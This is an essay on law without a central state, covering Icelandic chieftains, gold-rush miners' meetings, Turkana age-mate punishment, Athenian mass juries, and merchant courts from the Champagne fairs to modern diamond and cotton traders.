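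In *Private Creation and Enforcement of Law*, first published in 1979, the economist David Friedman regards this as a particularly pure case of private enforcement. He also shows how the law suited a country without detectives. Isegoria's *Private Creation and Enforcement of Law* (2006), a blog post, reprints his account of the difference between killing and murder. A killer could make amends by paying, but a murderer could face outlawry even if he offered to pay. Friedman explains that the difference depended on whether the killer announced the deed promptly or tried to hide it. Neighbors could judge that much more easily than his intentions. Grágás is harsher than his account suggests, because it prescribes outlawry for ordinary killings too. Payment was usually part of a settlement that the two sides reached to avoid or replace a verdict.

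Victims had reasons to go to this trouble, including compensation and family honor, while chieftains needed to keep their followers. A farmer could leave his chieftain for another, and a chieftain without enough followers could not do his job. According to Gogłoza, chieftains attracted followers with feasts, gifts and above all promises of effective help in disputes, and some who lost their followers had to give up or sell their position. A chieftain who turned away a follower with a good case therefore risked losing others. His refusal was a signal, like a missed boycott in the two-buyer model, but it showed that he was not worth following.

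### Haflidi's hand

Haflidi Masson, who had hosted the writing of the law, was involved in one of the best-known disputes of the period. By 1120 he was in conflict with another chieftain, Thorgils Oddason, because of fights between their dependents. At the Althing, Thorgils struck Haflidi with an axe and maimed his hand. Haflidi prosecuted him and won a sentence of full outlawry.

Thorgils stayed at home and gathered armed men. When Haflidi rode out to seize Thorgils's property, there were too many men there for him to do it. The next summer both men brought hundreds of supporters to the Althing, and a battle seemed likely until churchmen and other mediators talked them into a settlement. Thorgils let Haflidi set the compensation, on condition that Thorgils would not be exiled or lose his chieftaincy. Haflidi named such a large sum that one man mocked it as excessive for the injury.

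Everyone knew that the court had outlawed Thorgils, and hundreds of people helped him anyway. But the verdict probably strengthened Haflidi's bargaining position, since Thorgils ended up paying heavily. In *Bloodtaking and Peacemaking* (1990), the legal historian William Ian Miller interprets many Icelandic lawsuits this way, as moves in a feud alongside threats, vengeance and arbitration. People went to court partly to win over those who had not yet taken a side. Most disputes ended in mediation or arbitration.

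### Selling a claim

An ordinary farmer could not raise an army of supporters as Haflidi could. According to Friedman, a victim could instead transfer his claim to someone stronger, who prosecuted the case and kept some or all of the proceeds. Friedman argues that an offender who resisted made things worse for himself, because every further injury led to another lawsuit and drew more people into the coalition against him.

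Suppose a claim is worth 100 if it succeeds. The victim has a 10 percent chance of winning alone, and a chieftain has an 80 percent chance. Both are better off if the chieftain buys the claim for any price between 10 and 80. The offender then expects to lose 80 instead of 10, so the sale restores most of the deterrent. But the victim's share depends on how many chieftains want the claim. If several compete, he may get close to 80, while a single buyer need offer little more than 10. The victim may find no buyer if the offender is the only powerful man nearby.

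*Hrafnkel's Saga*, which many scholars consider largely fictional, tells of such a case. A chieftain kills a poor farmer's son, and the farmer hands the claim to his nephew Sam. At the Althing, the chieftains Sam asks for help all refuse, until two brothers from a distant part of the country agree. Their men crowd around the court so the defendant cannot get near it, and Sam wins. Six years later the defeated chieftain takes everything back by force.

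The historian Jesse Byock, like Friedman, thinks the system contained violence fairly well, and he describes chieftains as brokers who negotiated on behalf of farmers. But he focuses more on what farmers gave up for this help. In several sagas, a farmer signs over his land in return for protection.

Many Icelanders could not choose a chieftain. To do so, a man had to own a farm, or rent one and keep a dairy herd. Gogłoza cites a medieval count of 4,560 farmers with full rights at the start of the twelfth century, in a population of about 60,000, or roughly one person in thirteen. Most of the others were laborers and dependents. The law required adults without land to join a farmer's household, usually for a year at a time, and they counted as followers of whichever chieftain the farmer supported. Even a qualified farmer normally had to choose a chieftain from his own quarter of the country.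 Gogłoza is arguing against anarchists who present Iceland as a free market in government, but the same facts weaken Friedman's case. Competition between chieftains protected people who could leave their chieftain, but it protected everyone else only if their master took up their cause.

### Friedman's death count and the sources behind it

Friedman's best evidence that the system worked is a comparison of death rates. Even in the period of civil war that ended it, from 1208 to 1260, he counted only about 350 people killed in battle or executed. In a population of 60,000, that comes to about 11 deaths per 100,000 people a year, close to the American murder rate when he was writing and about double the recent one. But the comparison favors Iceland, because his count leaves out ordinary killings and relies on sagas about chieftains, which were much less likely to record the deaths of servants.

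The sagas fall into two main groups. The family sagas, including *Hrafnkel's Saga*, mostly concern the years before 1030, but their authors lived in the thirteenth century or later. The contemporary sagas cover the twelfth and thirteenth centuries and are more reliable about events. Sturla Thordarson, who wrote the most important of them, was a chieftain and took part in the civil war, so he knew what had happened but was not neutral. The saga about Haflidi and Thorgils belongs to this second group, though its author probably wrote about a century after the axe blow.

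Miller and Byock both use the family sagas as evidence of how Icelanders conducted disputes, even where the events are invented. They argue that the audience knew how lawsuits and feuds worked and would have noticed nonsense. This is persuasive for the period when the sagas were written but less so for the tenth century. The law books set out the procedure in great detail but give little idea of how often people followed it. Their main manuscripts are also private collections from the last years of the Commonwealth, and they may mix rules in force with obsolete ones. Where the sagas and the law books agree, as they do on private prosecution and outlawry, the outline is fairly secure, but any count of deaths or lawsuits is much less so.

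### How the chieftaincies ran together

A chieftaincy was private property, which its owner could sell, give away or leave to an heir. At its height the system had several dozen chieftaincies, with forty-eight votes on the law council. By the early thirteenth century about half a dozen families controlled nearly all the chieftaincies. One common explanation is the tithe, a church tax that Iceland adopted in 1097. Many chieftains owned the churches on their land and kept part of the money, so they had an income that did not depend on satisfying their followers.

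When one family held every chieftaincy in a district, farmers there had nobody else to turn to, so their claims sold for less. The families fought one another for decades. Several of their leaders became retainers of the Norwegian king, and between 1262 and 1264 the Icelanders agreed to pay him taxes in return for peace.

Classification survived all this well. There was still one body of law and one council to interpret it, and people still brought lawsuits during the civil war. But competition between enforcers broke down. Neutrality was the weakest of the legal attributes, because the chieftains who chose the judges were also the most important litigants and could surround a court with armed men. Friedman is right that private parties enforced a common law for about three centuries. His argument that transferable claims protected the weak holds mainly for the earlier part of that period,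 when a farmer in trouble still had several chieftains to choose from.

### Rules made in an afternoon

The California gold rush began in January 1848, as the United States was taking the territory from Mexico. The American military governor abolished the Mexican mining laws a few weeks later, and Congress did not replace them until 1866. Tens of thousands of men were soon digging on federal land that none of them had legal title to, and there were hardly any officials to stop them from fighting over it.

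Miners in the California gold camps usually set their rules at a meeting, sometimes within days of a gold strike. They elected a chairman and voted on how large a claim could be, how to mark it and how often its holder had to work it. On very rich ground, a claim might measure only ten feet on each side. A man could often hold his claim by leaving his tools in the hole, but if he stayed away too long, anyone could take it over. Another meeting, or a jury of miners, heard disputes. If the loser refused to leave, the other miners could drive him off together.

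Hadfield and Weingast count these camps as cases of law without a state. The camps easily pass their test for legal order, since an identifiable body deliberately announced the rules. The legal historian Andrea McDowell also stresses that the rules were made deliberately, and disagrees with writers who treat the camps as an example of spontaneous order. The miners moved motions and counted votes. The economists Richard Zerbe and Leigh Anderson argue that shared ideas of fairness, such as equal claims and majority rule, served as focal points that helped strangers settle on rules. The miners then backed those rules with the threat of force.

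Enforcement in the gold camps was only partly decentralized, however. When a meeting voted to expel someone and its members carried out the expulsion as a group, they acted jointly, unlike Hadfield and Weingast's buyers, who each decide alone. Taking part also required little sacrifice, because a miner lost perhaps a few hours of digging and had the whole camp's support.

It is harder to explain why men who might leave in a month cared about the rules at all. The economic historians Karen Clay and Gavin Wright offer a good answer. Most claims ran out quickly, so a miner who held one would soon be looking for another, perhaps one that somebody else had neglected. They found that the camps' codes dealt as much with when a newcomer could take over a claim as with the holder's rights. Since each miner expected to be in both positions, he had reason to favor rules that were fair to both. But these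 rules made property less secure than admirers of the camps have suggested. As more men arrived, they could also call a new meeting and vote to make the claims smaller.

The economist John Umbeck argued that violence over claims was rare because most miners carried guns and could do roughly equal damage. But the historian Randolph Roth and his colleagues estimated that an adult who lived from 1850 to 1865 in one of eight gold-rush California counties outside San Francisco had at least a 1 in 72 chance of being murdered. That is about 87 murders per 100,000 adults a year, far above Friedman's figure for Iceland. The counties included ranching districts as well as mining ones, and many of the killings began with drink or gambling. Umbeck could therefore be right about claims, but miners' meetings evidently did not bring general peace.

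The rules also excluded many people. In the summer of 1848, the military governor estimated that more than half of the roughly 4,000 people working in the gold district were Indians. Within a few years, newcomers had driven most of them out, often by killing them. Many camps expelled Mexicans and Chileans. The mining code of Columbia, a town in the southern mines, barred Asians and Pacific Islanders from mining. It also barred anyone who sold them a claim from holding another one there for six months. The miners thus enforced racial exclusion by punishing people who dealt with those the group had excluded. Hadfield and Weingast's buyers never punish anyone for such dealings.

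Universality was therefore the weakest attribute by far. The exclusions fit the model's prediction about the peasant C, whose help the other buyers do not need. Once thousands of armed Americans had arrived, they could defend their claims without help from Chinese or Indian miners and had no self-interested reason to protect those miners. But the American miners were also openly racist, and racism alone would have produced the same rules.

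### Cowards and their age mates

The Turkana, about a million people in northern Kenya who live mainly from herding, maintain order with much less formal organization than the miners, whose meetings had chairmen and written minutes. From time to time several hundred warriors gather to raid a neighboring group's cattle. Each runs about a 1 percent risk of being killed, or about 18 percent over twenty raids. People who stay at home or hang back also benefit from the cattle and security that a raid brings, so there is a strong temptation to let others fight.

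In *Punishment sustains large-scale cooperation in prestate warfare*, Mathew and Boyd (2011) studied 88 recent Turkana raids. Most of the men in a raiding party were neither relatives nor everyday companions, yet they still cooperated on a large scale. Mathew and Boyd attribute this partly to the punishment of free riders. The community criticizes a coward, and his age mates, men born within a few years of one another who herd and fight together, may also beat him and fine him livestock.

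The anthropologist Sarah Mathew (2017), in *How the second-order free rider problem is solved in a small-scale society*, asked why age mates bother to punish cowards. She told Turkana adults short stories about a warrior who sees another man act like a coward on a raid. In some versions the warrior punishes the coward appropriately, and in others he does nothing, punishes too harshly or punishes an innocent man. After each story she asked seven questions, including whether the warrior had done wrong, whether he deserved punishment himself, and whether the listener would refuse to help him or to let him marry into the family. Seventy people compared the warrior who punished appropriately with the one who did nothing, and sixty judged the warriors who punished too harshly or punished an innocent man.

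Listeners disapproved much more of the man who did nothing than of the one who punished properly. They also condemned excessive and mistaken punishment. In a similar study of adultery, for which the husband's clan may beat the offender and seize his animals, 59 people answered in much the same way. Another 38 people disapproved more of a warrior who hit back at his punishers if he had deserved the punishment.

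Mathew's statistics overstate the certainty of these results, because her tests appear to treat each person's seven answers as if they came from seven different people. The gap between punishing and doing nothing is large enough to remain statistically significant after any reasonable correction. But her finding that people judged harsh punishment more severely than inaction would no longer be significant if each person's seven answers were nearly identical.

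Many Turkana evidently think that people who fail to punish others deserve punishment themselves. Hadfield and Weingast left such punishment out of their model. But Mathew found no reported case of anyone directly punishing a man for failing to punish. She suggests that such failures may be rare or hard to notice, or that milder consequences are enough. Men could have sufficient motive to punish if shirking this duty made it harder to get help or a wife, but her evidence that it does consists of people's responses to stories.

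### Classifying without a court

Mathew's participants were also more likely to call a punishment wrong if the punisher had acted without consulting anyone or came from outside the group responsible for punishing, even when the coward was guilty. A Turkana warrior therefore cannot rely on his private judgment, or what Hadfield and Weingast would call his idiosyncratic logic. His age mates have to agree first, and their agreement classifies the conduct. The clan has this role in cases of adultery. In Hart's terms, the Turkana have secondary rules, although no official administers them.

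Hadfield, Mathew and Mwangi (2024), in *Normative Infrastructure Supports Within-Group Adaptation Among the Turkana*, examine whether such a system can change its own rules. Competition between groups can spread better norms, but only slowly and only if some group already has them. The researchers propose that competition also favored groups with good methods for classifying acts and enforcing norms, which they call normative infrastructure. A group that inherits good infrastructure can then revise a particular norm quickly, without waiting for a rival group to displace it. The researchers used stories to draw out these methods from 202 Turkana participants and examined how closely the results resemble a legal order.

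In 2025, Hadfield and Mathew published a paper with Danson Mwangi and Samir Reynolds whose title states its conclusion, *Meta-norms generate stable yet adaptable normative social order in a politically decentralized society*. Meta-norms are norms about how to judge and enforce other norms. Rachel Kendal, who edited the journal issue the paper appeared in, seems to describe this study in the Royal Society's *Diversifying cultural evolution research* (2025). She credits it with showing that groups can adapt to new circumstances by changing their norms through voluntary enforcement, without a central legal authority.

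Turkana norms could plausibly change through decisions about new cases. Suppose a warrior's phone rings and gives away a raiding party's position. No custom covers this, but his age mates can meet, decide that he deserves a fine and collect it. Other men then know what to expect, although nobody has announced a rule. Researchers can use stories like this one to learn whether people would accept such a decision. To show that norms change this way, they would have to follow an actual rule as it changed. The idea that competition between groups produced the infrastructure over thousands of years is much harder to test.

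Uniqueness is the weakest attribute here. If one group of age mates fines the man with the phone and another laughs off the same mistake, no lawspeaker or council can reconcile the two judgments. This may matter little for cowardice, which most warriors recognize when they see it, but more for new or complicated questions. No fixed rule settles overlapping rights in livestock, for instance. Herders negotiate them case by case and cite whichever norms support their claims.

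In some other societies without police, outsiders have a different role, which is to mediate disputes. Singh and Garfield (2022) studied penalties among the Mentawai of Indonesia. About 75 percent of the non-governmental mediators people called in were third parties, especially shamans and elders, and people called in more mediators when a dispute put cooperation at greater risk. Singh and Garfield conclude that the penalties served mainly to restore relations between the two sides and less to enforce norms. A Mentawai elder who helps set a penalty may therefore not need to organize a wider boycott, as long as the two families accept the payment and resume cooperating.

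## Classical Athens: mass juries and private enforcement

Unlike the Turkana, classical Athens had a formal court that could rule on almost any dispute. But it had no public prosecutor and no police force to investigate crimes. As in Iceland, private citizens had to bring the cases and often had to enforce the results. Athens filled its juries with hundreds of citizens chosen by lot, whereas in Iceland the chieftains picked a few dozen farmers as judges.

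### How a case reached a verdict

Only the victim could bring a private suit, or his family if someone had killed him. Any adult male citizen could bring a public suit, but he faced a penalty if he dropped the case or won less than a fifth of the votes. Aristotle's *Athenian Constitution*, which one of his pupils may have written, describes the procedure. Most private claims above ten drachmas, a few days' wages, went first to an arbitrator. If either side rejected his decision, officials sealed the evidence in urns and sent the case to a jury of 201, or 401 if more than 1,000 drachmas was at stake. Public cases usually had about 500 jurors, and the most important had 1,500.

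Jurors were male citizens over thirty who had volunteered for a yearly panel of 6,000. On the day of a trial, officials drew lots to decide who would serve and in which courtroom, so nobody could know in advance whom to bribe. Litigants spoke for themselves, timed by a water clock. The presiding magistrate gave no instructions on the law, and the jurors did not discuss the case. Each juror received two bronze ballots, one with a pierced stem and one with a solid stem. He hid the stems with his hand, dropped the ballot that counted into one urn and put the other in a second. A crier announced the totals, and a tie went to the defendant. The jurors gave no reasons for their verdict, and it could not be appealed.

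### Collecting what the court had awarded

*Against Evergus and Mnesibulus*, a speech that survives under Demosthenes' name, shows how much work could remain after a verdict. In the 350s BC the speaker, a rich man commanding a warship, had to recover equipment that two earlier commanders, Demochares and Theophemus, owed to the city. A court ruled against both. Demochares then returned his share, but Theophemus stayed out of sight. The Council, which ran the city's daily business, told the serving commanders to recover the equipment however they could.

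The speaker went to Theophemus's house with the Council's decree and a servant of the magistrates, and had citizens called in from the street as witnesses. When he tried to take goods as security, Theophemus punched him in the mouth and the speaker hit back. Theophemus sued him for assault and won. According to the speaker, he offered to pay, but Theophemus seized fifty of his sheep and their shepherd instead. Theophemus's brother and brother-in-law then broke into the speaker's farm and carried off the furniture. The neighbors' servants shouted for help from the roofs. A passer-by named Hagnophilus came but watched from next door, because he did not think it right to enter the house while its owner was away.

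These bystanders served mainly as witnesses and punished nobody. They needed to know what the courts had decided, because seizing property could be lawful for a man who had won a judgment but robbery for anyone else. The speaker stressed that the brother and brother-in-law had won no judgment against him.

Demosthenes also had trouble collecting on a judgment after he won a suit against Aphobus, one of the guardians who had mismanaged his inheritance. In *Against Onetor*, he complains that Aphobus then stripped the disputed land of its produce and every tool that could be moved.

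The city did punish some offenders itself. Eleven officials ran the jail and executed confessed thieves without trial. Other officials sold confiscated property or inspected goods and weights in the market, and the Council could imprison people who defaulted on payments to the state. The city mostly used official force to protect public money and deal with obvious crimes.

### The case for common knowledge

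In *Building Legal Order in Ancient Athens* (2015), Hadfield and Weingast applied their model to the city with Federica Carugati, a scholar of ancient political economy. They argue that Athens was stable and prosperous without much centralized coercion because its institutions created common knowledge of what Athenians would punish and gave private enforcers reasons to act.

The scale of the courts makes the first claim plausible. The yearly panel was about a fifth of the roughly 30,000 adult male citizens. *Civic Engagement and the Athenian Jury* (Lanni, 2026) cites an estimate that 1,500 to 2,000 jurors served on each of about 200 court days a year. Courts also stood among the market stalls, where passers-by stopped to listen. A large share of citizens therefore heard arguments and verdicts together.

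A large jury also gave a good indication of what other citizens thought. Suppose 55 percent of citizens would condemn a certain act after hearing the case. A single judge drawn by lot would condemn it 55 percent of the time, but a jury of 201 would do so about 92 percent of the time and a jury of 501 about 99 percent. This calculation assumes that the volunteer jurors resembled other citizens, which is doubtful, since ancient writers portray them as mostly poor and old. It also ignores the chance that a clever speech would sway everyone at once.

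In *Against Meidias*, a speech against a rich man who had hit him at a festival, Demosthenes told the jury that laws are only inscribed letters and cannot run to help a victim who cries out. He said they have power only if citizens uphold them. He was asking for votes, not a boycott, but he also recalled that spectators had hissed Meidias when he entered the theater, before they had heard Demosthenes' case. When an offense was this blatant, people could agree on a sanction without a verdict.

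### The reforms

Predicting a jury's vote was harder when people were unsure what the law was. For much of the fifth century, the Assembly, the mass meeting of citizens, made rules by simple majority vote, and nobody had a complete collection of the laws in force. Between 410 and 399 BC, the Athenians revised and republished their laws. Officials could no longer apply unwritten laws, and the Assembly's decrees could no longer override written ones. New laws had to pass through separate boards of lawmakers. Carugati, Hadfield and Weingast argue that these changes made the classification of wrongs more stable. The economists Fleck and Hanssen, in *Engineering the Rule of Law in Ancient Athens*, also date the start of the rule of law to the fourth century, and argue that the Athenians had dismantled checks that might have supported it in the fifth.

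The reforms made the text of the laws more stable, but juries did not always follow it. Although jurors swore to vote according to the laws, no official could hold them to account for their votes. For example, the amnesty of 403 BC barred most prosecutions over what people had done under the oligarchy, but for years afterwards litigants in unrelated cases accused their opponents of having supported the oligarchy.

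### Unpredictable verdicts and predictable arguments

In *Social Norms in the Courts of Ancient Athens* (2009), Lanni argues that individual verdicts were hard to predict. Precedent did not bind juries, and most statutes did not define the offense. Litigants treated a statute as one piece of evidence among many, and some never mentioned the one they were suing under. They spent much of their time discussing character. In one inheritance case, the speaker accused his opponent of being stingy toward the city, cheating relatives, committing incest with his mother and failing to repay friends. Another litigant had to defend himself for walking fast and talking loudly.

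Two speeches survive from a dispute over whether Demosthenes deserved an honorary crown. His rival Aeschines began by discussing the relevant laws at length. Demosthenes dealt with them in nine short sections and spoke mainly about his service to Athens. Aeschines won less than a fifth of the votes. The jurors may have rejected his legal arguments, or they may have thought the law mattered less than Demosthenes' record. Similarly, it seems to have been unclear even at the time what the jury had condemned Socrates for in 399 BC. Lanni mentions the possibility that jurors simply disliked the way he defended himself.

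Lanni nevertheless thinks the courts helped keep order, because Athenians could predict the arguments even when they could not predict the outcome. A man who had neglected his parents or dodged military service could expect to hear about it in any later case, whatever the subject. She estimates that, at ten cases a day, about 4,000 litigants would appear in court each year, or an average of about four appearances per citizen in thirty years. If neglecting his parents raised a man's chance of losing by ten percentage points each time, he would lose 0.4 more cases on average over that time, and losing could mean a heavy fine or exile. One litigant said openly that he had spent more on public services than the city required to improve his position if he ever ended up in court.

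This gives people a reason to behave well in general, but Hadfield and Weingast's seller needs to know whether one particular delivery will bring a boycott. Convicting honest sellers weakens the threat of a boycott just as it weakens official fines. In the running example, a joint boycott costs the seller 54 and cheating saves 30, so the jury's conviction rate would have to be at least 56 percentage points higher for cheats than for honest sellers to deter cheating. The jury could do this without giving reasons for its verdicts.

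The Athenians seem to have valued predictability in some kinds of cases. Harvard Law School's *Tracing the rule of law to classical Athens*, an article about Lanni's 2006 book on the courts, reports her view that they applied the rule of law especially in homicide and maritime cases. Athens depended on imported grain, and foreign merchants could trade elsewhere if they could not predict how its courts would treat their contracts.

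### What the surviving speeches can show

The argument of Carugati, Hadfield and Weingast depends on verdicts having been predictable enough to guide conduct, but Lanni thinks that statutes gave little guidance on how a case would end. Harris, a historian of Greek law, describes a formalist school that reads the speeches very differently from her, holding that litigants argued from the wording of the laws and did not appeal to general fairness. According to Aristotle's account, litigants in private suits also swore to keep to the point, though the inheritance speech suggests that they interpreted the oath loosely.

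About a hundred courtroom speeches survive from the years between 420 and 323 BC. Later scholars preserved only those attributed to ten admired orators, so most come from people who could get an excellent speechwriter, and the writers may have revised them before publication. Usually the opponent's speech is missing and the result is unknown. The speeches are good evidence of what professionals thought would persuade a jury, but not of how often an attack on someone's character outweighed a clear statute.

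They may also make the courts look less predictable than they were. When both sides can foresee the verdict, the likely loser has reason to settle or accept the arbitrator's decision, so a jury would hear mostly doubtful cases even if the law were clear. But likely losers did not always do so. Theophemus let the suit over the ship's equipment go to a verdict without offering any defense.

It is even harder to show that the courts made people behave. Lanni concedes that the evidence cannot separate the effect of verdicts from the effects of gossip, upbringing or official penalties. The 2015 argument has the same problem, because we would also expect a peaceful and prosperous Athens if people had simply absorbed the same values.

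### Who could judge and who could sue

At least nine in ten of Athens' roughly 300,000 inhabitants could never sit on a jury. Women depended on male guardians to act for them in court. With few exceptions, slaves could not bring or defend a case, and their owners did so for them. Resident foreigners could bring at least private claims, though Brewminate's *An Introduction to the Athenian Legal System* notes that scholars disagree about their rights. Other foreigners could sue in commercial cases but otherwise needed special permission from the Assembly.

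These distinctions also affected enforcement. In *Against Evergus and Mnesibulus*, the men plundering the farm were about to take the speaker's son as though he were a slave, but a neighbor stopped them by telling them whose son he was. The neighbor only had to show that the boy was free, without arguing that seizing a child was wrong.

Athens's exclusion of women and slaves fits Hadfield and Weingast's prediction that a classifier can neglect people whose help the enforcers do not need. Foreign merchants, whose trade the city did need, had better access to the courts. But this pattern only weakly supports the model, because Greek cities with quite different courts also excluded women and slaves.

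### Voting without explaining

A verdict without stated reasons can coordinate sanctions against a particular person. Citizens who knew that a man had lost his civil rights could report him if he tried to sit on a jury, even if they didn't know why he had lost them. Demochares did not need reasons to return the equipment either. But people deciding how to act need to know which acts will lead to a conviction, and this is why public reasoning matters in Hadfield and Weingast's account. Athenians could learn something about this from the written laws and from hearing both sides argue, but they could not learn which arguments had persuaded the jurors.

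A mass jury may not even have a shared reason to give. Suppose 200 of 501 jurors vote to convict a man because he broke a contract, and another 100 because he beat his father. He loses by 300 votes to 201, although most jurors rejected each ground. A small panel of experts could discuss the case and agree on an explanation. But *On the Benefits and Costs of Legal Expertise* (Fleck and Hanssen 2011) points out that experts can also use their knowledge to skew decisions in their own favor. Hundreds of amateurs chosen by lot were much harder to corrupt. The same advantage attracts people who want citizen juries to set norms for AI agents.

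If the jurors had voted on each ground separately, everyone would have learned whether breaking the contract was enough for a conviction. The Athenians could have done this, since in many cases they already voted once on guilt and again on the penalty. But in this example the jurors would then have acquitted the man on both grounds, even though 300 of the 501 wanted to convict him.

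## Merchant courts, trade associations and the law against boycotts

Athenian courts sat among the market stalls, so news of a verdict spread quickly to other traders. Enforcement was harder among long-distance merchants. In the thirteenth century, traders from Italy, Flanders and much of France met at the Champagne fairs, a yearly cycle of six fairs in four towns east of Paris. A merchant who promised good cloth there and later delivered poor cloth might be across the Alps by the time the buyer complained. In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) asked how a judge who could not reach such a merchant might still get him to pay. Their model of trade fairs preceded Weingast's work with Hadfield.

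### A judge who keeps records

Each trader in the model deals with one partner per period and never meets the same one twice. An honest trade earns each side 1. A trader who cheats an honest partner earns more, but the partner loses more than the cheat gains. If all traders know each other's histories, they can refuse to deal with cheats and need no judge. If they know nothing about each other, a cheat loses no future business, so everyone cheats.

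Before dealing, each trader pays the judge a fee to find out whether the other owes damages from an earlier case. If neither does, they trade. If one cheats, the other can then complain, and the judge awards damages. Nobody can force the loser to pay, but the judge records any refusal and reports it to whoever asks.

People must have a motive to take each step. In the most demanding of the paper's numerical examples, cheating earns 7 instead of 1, and money next period is worth 0.9 times as much as money now. The winner receives only half the value of what the loser gives up in damages, perhaps because the loser has to sell property to pay them.

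| Step | What the trader gives up | Why it is still worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Asking about the partner | 0.33 | only those who asked can complain, and partners cheat anyone who cannot |
| Trading honestly | 6, the extra gain from cheating | a cheat has to pay damages, which cost him 6 |
| Complaining | 3 | the victim receives 3 |
| Paying damages | 6 | a clean record is worth 6 in future trade |
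| Turning away someone who owes damages | nothing | that person would cheat anyway |

A clean record is worth 6 because each later trade earns 1 minus the fee of 0.33, and 0.67 × 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 6. The fee would be hard to collect if asking only helped to punish cheats, since each trader would leave that to others. Milgrom and colleagues avoid this free-rider problem by letting traders complain only if they have asked. Traders also lose nothing by turning away a cheat, because he has no clean record left to protect, whereas Hadfield and Weingast's buyers have to give up a good purchase to turn a seller away.

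The damages must be neither too low nor too high. Let α be the gain from cheating, Q the cost of asking, C the cost of complaining, and f(J) what it costs the loser to pay damages of J. Honest trade is an equilibrium if

max(α − 1, f(C)) ≤ f(J) ≤ (1 − Q) · δ/(1 − δ).

Damages must be high enough to make cheating unprofitable and complaining worthwhile, but low enough that the loser would rather pay than leave the market. A victim who expects the loser to leave won't complain. In the example, only one level of damages works. If traders came to the fairs less often and δ fell to 0.8, a clean record would be worth only 2.7 and no level would work.

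In this basic model, the judge never makes a mistake and the traders never disagree about what counts as cheating. Milgrom and colleagues also consider a dishonest judge who threatens to report a false debt unless a trader pays him. A trader who gives in once can expect the same demand every time, so he usually does better to refuse and miss one period's trade. With the numbers in the table, though, he would give in, because he could make up to 6.67 by paying a small bribe and then cheating his partner, compared with 6 by refusing. Raising δ to 0.91 would be enough to make him refuse. Bribes from traders who really owe damages are harder to prevent, because the judge and the cheat both gain by hiding the debt.

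### Who enforced judgments at the fairs

Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, deny that the fairs had any private judges. The counts of Champagne ran four levels of courts and appointed the fair-wardens, the officials who heard merchants' disputes. By the 1260s the wardens could confiscate goods, impose fines and jail debtors. Town and church courts competed with the wardens for cases. One priory's court had jurisdiction for the first week of the autumn fair at Provins and was so popular with merchants that it regularly sat until midnight on the last day.

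The 1990 model survives some of this criticism. Milgrom and colleagues allow that the judge could be a local official and mention that the fairs jailed cheats, but they were mainly concerned with merchants who had already left the fairs. After about 1260 the wardens did use a kind of boycott against such merchants. They wrote to the authorities wherever a debtor was staying and asked them to make him pay. If at least three letters failed, the wardens could threaten to ban from the fairs every merchant under those authorities.

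In 1299 the wardens asked the mayor of London to arrest a Florentine merchant over a debt of 1,600 livres. The mayor heard the merchant's side and decided that he owed nothing, so the wardens threatened to ban the merchants of London. The model cannot represent this disagreement between two authorities because it contains only one judge. The threats could also take years to have any effect. Florence put the wardens off for four years in one case, and its officials once replied that they were too busy to deal with an unpaid debt.

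There is no evidence that the wardens used such bans for ordinary debts before 1260, although the fairs had by then been flourishing for some eighty years. Edwards and Ogilvie suggest that a merchant who fled his debts had to stay away from the most important market in Europe for good, because the courts could seize him if he came back. On this account, the debtor still pays to protect his future trade, as in the 1990 model, but he fears the wardens rather than other merchants' refusal to trade with him.

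The fairs declined once their rulers stopped treating all merchants alike. The French crown took over Champagne in 1285. In January 1297, during a conflict with Flanders, royal officials arrested the Flemish merchants at one of the fairs and sold their goods. Tax revenue from five of the six fairs fell from 8,383 livres in 1296 to 3,320 in 1298–99, though the war would have reduced trade anyway.

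Kadens, in *The Medieval Law Merchant*, argues against the belief that medieval merchants created a uniform commercial law and applied it across Europe. In thirteenth-century England, "law merchant" mostly meant faster procedures and special rules of evidence. Commercial rules varied from port to port. If a ship sank and its crew saved some of the cargo, one rule gave the carrier half the freight charge, another gave the full charge, and a third made the amount depend on how far the ship had sailed. Kadens traces the idea of a universal law largely to English polemics of the seventeenth century.

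A model of one fair with one judge works without a universal law, but only if exclusion from that fair hurts merchants, who could often trade elsewhere. In the fourteenth century the Hanseatic League, an association of trading towns, expelled a German merchant named Tideman Bloumeroot. Its members could no longer form partnerships with him or ship goods on the same vessel. He became a citizen of Bruges, set up as a moneychanger and was one of the richest men in town when he died.

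The law merchant still has defenders. *One More Time With Feeling*, a paper from the Mercatus Center, rejects the claims that private arbitration has always depended on the state and that the law merchant is a myth. Its answer to the second claim concerns modern trade, so it does little to support the medieval story. Dyble (2025), in *The Twentieth-Century Origins of the Medieval Lex Mercatoria Thesis*, says historians have found virtually no evidence of universal customary law. He thinks even moderate defenders are wrong to treat the gradual influence of merchants' habits on the law as proof that merchants once had a separate body of law.

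### Diamond dealers

Modern trades provide better evidence, because researchers can read their rules and interview their members. *Opting Out of the Legal System* (Bernstein 1992) describes the New York Diamond Dealers Club, which then had about 2,000 members. Dealers could make a binding sale with a handshake and the words "mazel u'broche" (luck and blessing). They had to take disputes with one another to the club's arbitrators, who were fellow members serving two-year terms. Dealers who went to court instead risked a fine or expulsion. The club received about 150 complaints a year, and 30 to 40 of them went to judgment.

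The arbitrators did not give reasons. In common disputes, dealers could rely on the club's rules or on well-known customs. In complicated cases neither side could predict the result, and many dealers believed that the arbitrators tended to split the difference. This encouraged them to settle. Penalties could be unpredictable too. One dealer who had falsely accused another of stealing a stone had to apologize publicly and give $50,000 to a Jewish charity.

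If the loser paid, the club kept the whole case secret. If he had not paid within ten working days, it posted his name and photograph in its rooms and informed the other diamond exchanges in a worldwide federation of twenty. Each exchange had promised to enforce the others' judgments as far as local law allowed.

Other dealers therefore only had to know that someone had failed to pay, not who had been right in the original quarrel, so there was little room for disagreement about whom to avoid. The judge in the Champagne model also reports only unpaid judgments. Like an Athenian verdict, such a notice can coordinate a boycott without giving reasons, but it is little help to a dealer planning an unusual transaction.

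Exclusion was expensive because club members handled about 80 percent of the rough diamonds entering the United States, and dealers relied heavily on one another for credit. Rabbinical courts could also ban Orthodox Jewish members from the community. Bernstein found that the club preferred suspension to expulsion, since an expelled dealer had nothing left to lose and might sue. Winners could ask a New York court to confirm an award, but they rarely needed to. The threat of doing so was effective partly because a court case would have made the default public.

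The system has since weakened. Richman reports in *An Autopsy of Cooperation* that diamond merchants have come to trust each other less in recent years and have lost confidence in the industry's arbitration.

### Cotton traders

Bernstein also studied the American cotton trade, whose private legal system dates from the mid-1800s. Its arbitrators write opinions and apply the trade's rules strictly, so merchants and mills can often predict how a case would end. Arbitration is quick and cheap, and losers generally pay promptly. A firm that ignores an award risks expulsion from its trade association, which notifies the other members.

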